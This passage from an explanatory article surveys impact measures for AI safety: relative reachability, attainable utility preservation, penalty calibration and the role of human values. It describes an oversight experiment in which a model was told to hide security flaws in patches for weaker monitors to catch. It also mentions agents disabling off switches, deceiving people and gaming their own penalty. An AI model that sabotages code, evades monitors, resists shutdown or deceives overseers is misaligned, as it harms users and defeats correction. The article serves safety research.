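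All three measures also discourage useful work. If the AI's job is to send a message $O$, the designers can exempt the message by comparing $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ with $P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)$. A second device sends random messages when the AI is off, so the same message is possible in both cases. The AI then has a reason to avoid every effect except those of its message. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message may still be very dangerous.

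### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent could still do after its action. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x,y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is the best chance of ever getting there.

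The simplest penalty is unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. This penalty is the same for every irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a gridworld called Box, an agent has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box down, the box gets stuck in a corner. If it pushes the box right, it can push the box back later, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact baseline either. Both routes incur the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one, into the corner, with every choice of baseline.

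Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all states. If $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ the baseline and $m$ the number of states, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; \text{reach}(s'_t, y) - \text{reach}(s_t, y)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over every state $y$.

Suppose a room has four possible states: the vase is intact or broken, and the robot is on the left or the right. The robot starts on the left with the vase intact, and in one step it can move to the other side or break the vase. In the baseline, it could reach all four states. After breaking the vase, it can never reach the two in which the vase is intact. Without discounting, breaking the vase therefore has a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5, and moving to the right has none.

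With a discount factor of 0.9, states that take longer to reach count for less. Breaking the vase lowers the reachability of "intact, left" from 1 to 0 and of "intact, right" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/4, or 0.475. Moving right puts the two left-hand states one step further away and incurs a penalty of 0.0475, which gives the robot a slight reason to avoid moving at all.

In the Box world, agents using relative reachability nearly always chose the better route. But the measure penalizes each additional loss less. If the room has many vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, breaking the second puts half of the remainder out of reach, and so on. With the stepwise baseline, breaking the tenth vase adds a penalty of only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no incentive to spare it.

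Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They also note that comparing all pairs of states is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld. Their later future-task method instead rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks it might be given. Naiff and Goel point out that this method is equivalent to relative reachability in worlds without chance.

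Measuring an agent's empowerment, or how much control it has over its future, may not show how much it has changed the world. An agent that destroyed a vase and put a dish of sushi in its place could have as much control as before.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers give the agent its task reward $R$ and a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which it never collects. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most total reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and did its best from then on. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the agent maximises

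$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator puts this change on a standard scale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot in the four-state room has two auxiliary rewards. One is 1 on every step that begins with the vase intact, and the other is 1 on every step that begins with the robot on the right. The discount factor is 0.9.

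| Action | Most it could get for an intact vase | Most it could get for being on the right | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 0.50 |

An intact vase gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 10. If the robot breaks the vase now, it gets only the current step's reward of 1, a loss of 9. The robot gets 9 for the right-hand side if it moves at once and 8.1 if it waits a step, a difference of 0.9. Breaking the vase is therefore penalized ten times as much as moving.

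This result depends on the auxiliary rewards. If the first one rewarded a *broken* vase instead, breaking it would raise the attainable total from 8.1 to 9, and the scaled penalty would be about 0.06. Moving right would then receive exactly the same penalty. Turner and colleagues generate the auxiliary rewards at random, hoping that actions that wreck things will interfere with many different goals, including the real goal that the designers haven't managed to write down.

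AUP penalises the robot for moving right even though the move makes it better at one of its auxiliary goals. It penalises gains because an agent penalised only for losses may stop people from switching it off, as in the off-switch tests.

Relative reachability and AUP belong to one family, which Krakovna and colleagues write as

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\bigr).$$

Each $x$ is something that could be valuable, $V_x$ is how much of it the agent could get, and $w_x$ is its weight. In relative reachability, each $x$ is a state to reach and $f$ counts only losses. In AUP, each $x$ is an auxiliary reward and $f$ counts gains and losses alike.

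### Early tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards. The agents in the last two columns planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| World | What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
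| Correction | Disable its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase, then put it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability used the never-acted baseline here and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so these results don't show that comparing goals is better than comparing states. Their more surprising finding was that five random rewards were enough. None of those rewards described the side effects, so the ability to achieve one goal must be closely tied to the ability to achieve others, at least in these small worlds.

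*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, with billions of possible states and patterns that can spread or collapse when an agent disturbs them. The paper said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in worlds that large and changeable.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent wander at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells. They scored its side effects by how much green patterns that the task reward ignored differed from how they would have developed on their own. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

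| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% of the other agent's | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder agent, penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state, often left the green patterns in better condition than AUP did. But it earned less reward on its tasks, and in the one where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none. In the other three tasks, little changed without the agent, so distance from the starting state was close to what the researchers were scoring.

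These were good results for 2020, though Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the environments they had trained in. The results also depended on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, which the researchers raised gradually during training. When its final value was too high, the agent learned to stand still.

### How strong the penalty should be

Armstrong and Levinstein worried in 2015 that designers might miss the safe range when adjusting the penalty. Designers could start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, and weaken it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might still do nothing after a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

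Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty while the system runs. A capable model proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness, $U(s,a)$. A group of weaker overseers, such as smaller models, also score each action. If $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|.$$

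The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, observes the harm $\ell_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

$\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ is how quickly the system reacts. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.3, a fully harmful outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless outcomes to offset a fully harmful one.

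Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm ends up at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their proof, the total rise in $\lambda$ equals $\eta$ times the total harm above the target. Once $\lambda$ is high enough, the system always takes the default action, which they assume is harmless, so $\lambda$ can't keep rising. The average excess harm per step therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

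The researchers tested the method on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a moderate one and a minimal one, which served as the default. On average, the researchers told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch half the time. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project. With a target of 5 per cent, the system chose a flawed patch in 5.0 per cent of cases and fixed 14.3 per cent of the bugs. Using only minimal patches fixed 12.0 per cent, while using only thorough ones fixed 29.0 per cent, but 55.0 per cent of the thorough patches were flawed.

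The system met its target, but the overseers added little. It fixed seven more bugs than the minimal patches did, but it also chose 15 flawed patches. If it had ignored the overseers and picked the thorough patch at random 9 per cent of the time, it would have chosen about as many flawed patches and fixed about 13.5 per cent of the bugs. The results were better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the model earned about as much reward as it did without oversight.

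Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits frequent, observable harms and not rare catastrophes, since the system has to detect harm before it can react. The method also measures how differently the overseers judge two actions instead of measuring changes in the world, so it penalizes even an action that they all consider safer than the default.

### Chaos

Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger now may alter the weather enough to delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they argue that only predictable impact should count. An AI that gives Alice an even chance of winning, whatever the voter eats for breakfast, has no predictable effect on the election.

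This reply makes impact depend on how much the agent knows. Suppose another AI knows that serving apricots raises the chance of a vote for Alice from 50 to 90 per cent, and that this vote will decide the election. Serving apricots then has a large predictable impact. That seems right, since this AI could be rigging the election. But the better an AI is at forecasting, the fewer low-impact actions it will find. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the mere news that an AI has acted might affect economic policy or the future of AI. In that case, every action has a large impact, and the AI can keep its impact low only by doing nothing.

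Naiff and Goel also point out that the agent computes its impact with its own model of the world, so it could lower its penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour. They found little research on this.

Measures based on options are less sensitive to chaos. A robot that leaves the vase alone can still put it on the shelf tomorrow, even though every air molecule will be in a different place than it otherwise would have been. But this works only if "the vase is on the shelf" counts as one state rather than a different state for each arrangement of the air.

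### Planets, vases and the choice of description

Naiff and Goel retell a case of Armstrong's that shows why physical size is the wrong measure of an action's impact. An AI realises that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass than that shift. So if the AI could restore the orbits by killing everyone, a penalty on displaced mass would favour doing so.

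Restricting the measure to large objects doesn't help, because it would still include planets. Designers could discount the distant future, but that would also excuse an AI that buries poison in containers that last 300 years. Naiff and Goel conclude that the measure has to reflect what matters to people.

Relative reachability depends on how someone divides the world into states, but not on mass. Suppose the description of the four-state room also records which of nine shelves the vase is on, and the robot can move the vase freely between them. The description now has 18 states with an intact vase and two with a broken one. Breaking the vase puts 18 of the 20 out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the vase is no more valuable than before. If the description leaves out the vase, the penalty is zero.

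Random auxiliary rewards don't remove this dependence. A random reward over a full physical description of a room would mostly depend on the positions of air molecules. The *SafeLife* experiments support this worry. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed number with a random combination of what the agent saw, AUP still worked well in one task but barely reduced side effects in the other three.

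For language models that act through software, people can write the description themselves. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent arguments that a tool's interface should include information about its effects. For an email tool, that information could include the fact that a message can't be unsent. This brings back the lists that impact measures were supposed to replace, but each tool's author has to list only that tool's effects.

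### Whether impact is about the state of the world

Turner came to think that comparing states was a mistake from the start. He argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (written as TurnTrout, 2019) that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. If you lose your keys, the world has hardly changed, but you can't get into your house. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but affect nobody. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the post, adds that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to someone who couldn't have reached it anyway.

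These examples convincingly show that the size of a physical change is a bad measure of its importance, in the sense people mean by "a big deal". States are still relevant, since any change in what someone can get requires some physical change.

Building this idea into a machine is harder. Another commenter, John Wentworth, notes that people's wishes may concern things that exist only in their picture of the world, such as the happiness of ghosts. If an AI preserves how well people *expect* to do, it has a reason to deceive them. TurnTrout gives a worse example, in which an AI distracts someone driving towards a cliff because they are about to notice it, which would lower their expectations. He concedes that the theory isn't yet exact enough to serve as an AI's objective and says that AUP is a way around this.

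However, AUP measures the agent's own abilities, not those of the people it affects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this is also true of the future-task method, and proposes a constraint on harm to others that takes priority over the agent's own goals. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key, its attainable utilities barely change because it can still get everything in the room, but everyone else loses access. More generally, limiting an agent's own abilities may not limit its total influence.

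### Whether values have to go in

Issa Rice, another commenter on TurnTrout's post, objected that an impact measure may seem pointless if it has to reflect what people care about. Designers wanted one because they couldn't write down human values, and an AI that fully understood those values would avoid bad side effects without a separate penalty. Matthew Barnett replied that slightly wrong values can be disastrous as a goal but may do little harm in a penalty. AUP gives some support to this reply, because it often protected the designers' real goal without including it among the auxiliary rewards.

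Naiff and Goel give further reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than values. An agent that overestimates its impact is too cautious, so errors in that direction are fairly safe. Crude proxies can also work. If the moon disappeared, that would be a good sign of high impact, even to someone who doesn't care about the moon, because so much else would change with it. People who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is important. Naiff and Goel say that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act.

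They suggest combining people's judgements cautiously, by counting an act as high-impact if anyone does:

$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B).$$

This avoids settling whose values are right, but it gives the most easily alarmed person a veto. If one person regarded every new building as a catastrophe, an AI could not design any.

A measure can also include values openly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts $\beta$ times the harm rate from the outcome of each action, so a change that harms nobody gets no penalty. Someone still has to choose $\beta$, the weight given to harm, and a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to how much it will give up to avoid harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals while they pursue another goal, and finds that their stated preferences can differ from the resources they use to prevent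 harm.
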